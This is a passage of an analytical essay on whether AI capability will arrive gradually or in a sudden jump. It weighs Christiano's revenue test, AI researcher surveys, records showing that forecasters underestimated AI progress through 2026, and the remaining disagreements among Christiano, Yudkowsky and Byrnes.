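| Yearly AI revenue, with no takeoff yet | Share of the jump view's range ruled out | Odds shift towards the gradual view | A 50% belief in a jump becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
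| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 times | 40% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 times | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 times | 14% |
| $10 trillion | all | no limit | 0% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. The figure excludes Google. On Christiano's assumptions, this revenue triples the odds on the gradual view, but someone who began 90% confident in a jump would still be 75% confident. Companies invest because they expect revenue, so multiplying this update by Greenblatt's two-to-one update on investment would count much of the same evidence twice.

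Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented the jump view's forecast. Byrnes does not regard LLMs as an early form of human-level AI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about their sales. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn at least $1 billion, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry.

Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that ordinary AI will not transform the world first. He argued that if LLMs were earning tens of trillions of dollars, the arrival of Byrnes's new kind of AI would matter much less. He asked what principle would allow ordinary AI to earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

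Both have a point, and how much a believer in jumps should update depends on where she expected revenue to stop growing. Suppose she had always expected it to reach at least $100 billion and spread her probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from there to $10 trillion. Then nothing up to July 2026 should have changed her mind. Revenue of $1 trillion would double the odds against her view, and $10 trillion would refute it.

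The gradual view has also made a risky forecast, since revenue still has to grow about a hundredfold to reach even $10 trillion. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A hundredfold rise would take about four years at the first rate, three at the second and a little over two at the third. The recent acceleration may not last. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

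If superintelligence arrived within a year, as Cotra's simple extrapolation implies, revenue would probably still be below $1 trillion, because customers need time to adopt a product. Under Christiano's test, that would count as evidence of a jump even if every model had followed the trend in capability.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys show how common each expectation is among people who work on AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earliest, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. The median respondent gave even odds that human-level AI would come by 2040–2050.

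AI Impacts has asked more specific questions in surveys since 2016. It defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question presents an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Two others ask how likely certain outcomes are after human-level AI arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported these medians.

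| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but only about 300 answered each of these questions. Answers also varied widely around the medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the middle half of the 2016 answers on explosive progress within two years ran from 5% to 50%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found opinion still split in interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities.

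Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 10% figure makes no sense. He reasoned that a machine built so differently from a person could hardly beat people at every task and be only slightly better overall, so it would be vastly better from the first day. This objection is serious because machines' skills are so uneven. The respondents may have been thinking of a looser kind of human-level AI than the one defined.

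Even if the answers are coherent, they are about what happens after AI reaches human level, not whether it gets there abruptly. Explosive technological progress is a change in the rate of progress, so a researcher could answer 80% to every question and still expect no jump in the level of capability.

The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers the 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Because the researchers were so wrong about what AI would do before human level, their forecasts of what it will do afterwards deserve only modest trust.

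### Forecasts that were too slow

That error was common. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

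| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
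| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts were too low, even though he was more bullish than most of the panel. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may have been too high. Most people correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Earlier forecasts were also too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 far underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and that forecasters in a 2023 contest underestimated progress again. Experts in that contest missed by more than the other forecasters.

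Very bold public predictions have done worse. By August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 12 it follows, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the boldest predictions and counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, so this record is compatible with Todd's.

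None of these surprises shows that AI capability jumped, because steady progress also surprises forecasters who underestimate its rate. If a forecaster expects some ability to double every year and it doubles every six months, after two years she will expect a fourfold gain and see a sixteenfold one. Todd describes similar errors in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch's index, that would have meant forecasting about 10 points a year instead of 14. After 18 months his forecast would have been 6 points too low, or about five months behind, even if every model had been exactly on the new trend line.

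His second mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is equal to a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

The timing of forecasting errors can help distinguish a single jump in capability from a misjudged rate of progress. After a single jump, a forecaster who restarts from the new level and keeps the old slope should do well. If the rate has changed, her forecasts will stay too low until she changes the slope as well. The repeated misses in one direction look more like a misjudged rate, though a series of small jumps could also produce them. Some of the surprise did come from sudden gains. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. But that was one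 test, and the first reasoning models were at most about two years ahead of trend on Epoch's broader index.

The record still gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Christiano had accepted in advance that an Olympiad gold would be some evidence for it. If skilled forecasters are often wrong about next year's benchmark scores, they should also be less confident that no jump is coming. This is a reason for wider error bars in both directions, but it doesn't make a jump the most likely outcome.

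The AI 2027 scenario has one of the better records. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to roughly 75% in July. The scenario forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario has AI move quickly through every intermediate level, so its success so far supports fast continuous growth. Its most dramatic forecast, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence, is still untested. At 65% of the original pace, that passage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

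### Where the forecasts still differ

The two sides can no longer be told apart by how alarmed they are. In September 2026 Christiano, who expects smooth progress, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The two sides differ on how long AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it becomes great at it. Christiano expected a substantial period of mediocrity. Yudkowsky, scaling down from human evolution, suggested that it might last a month, or possibly an hour. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, AI has already been a useful but limited AI researcher for many months. This is probably the gradualists' best result so far, because the two views made different predictions. Yudkowsky could answer that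 LLMs are not the kind of system he had in mind, and that the period he meant has not begun.

Christiano also predicted that jumps like AlphaGo's would become rarer as investment grew, because well-funded rivals would fill in the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that investment would reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, since he expected regulation to block many profitable uses. Investment did reach that scale, and the largest jumps in frontier models since then have amounted to months of progress, or two years at most.

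The output-doubling test remains unresolved and may never give a useful result. Yudkowsky said a four-year doubling of the world economy was more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end of the world, which makes the payout unattractive. AI has not had a large effect on output so far, as both of them would have expected at this stage.

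The clearest remaining disagreement is about what, if anything, will replace LLMs. Byrnes expected LLMs to go on mainly assisting skilled people instead of replacing them. That forecast already looks weak in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He also expects the successor to attract little money until it is close to superintelligence. Christiano expects a new approach to start out worse than the old one, as solar power and digital computers did, and to draw heavy investment well before it overtakes. Observers would then see the new approach catching up through continuous progress and have time to prepare. If Byrnes is right, the new approach will not appear on charts of AI progress until it has already overtaken LLMs.
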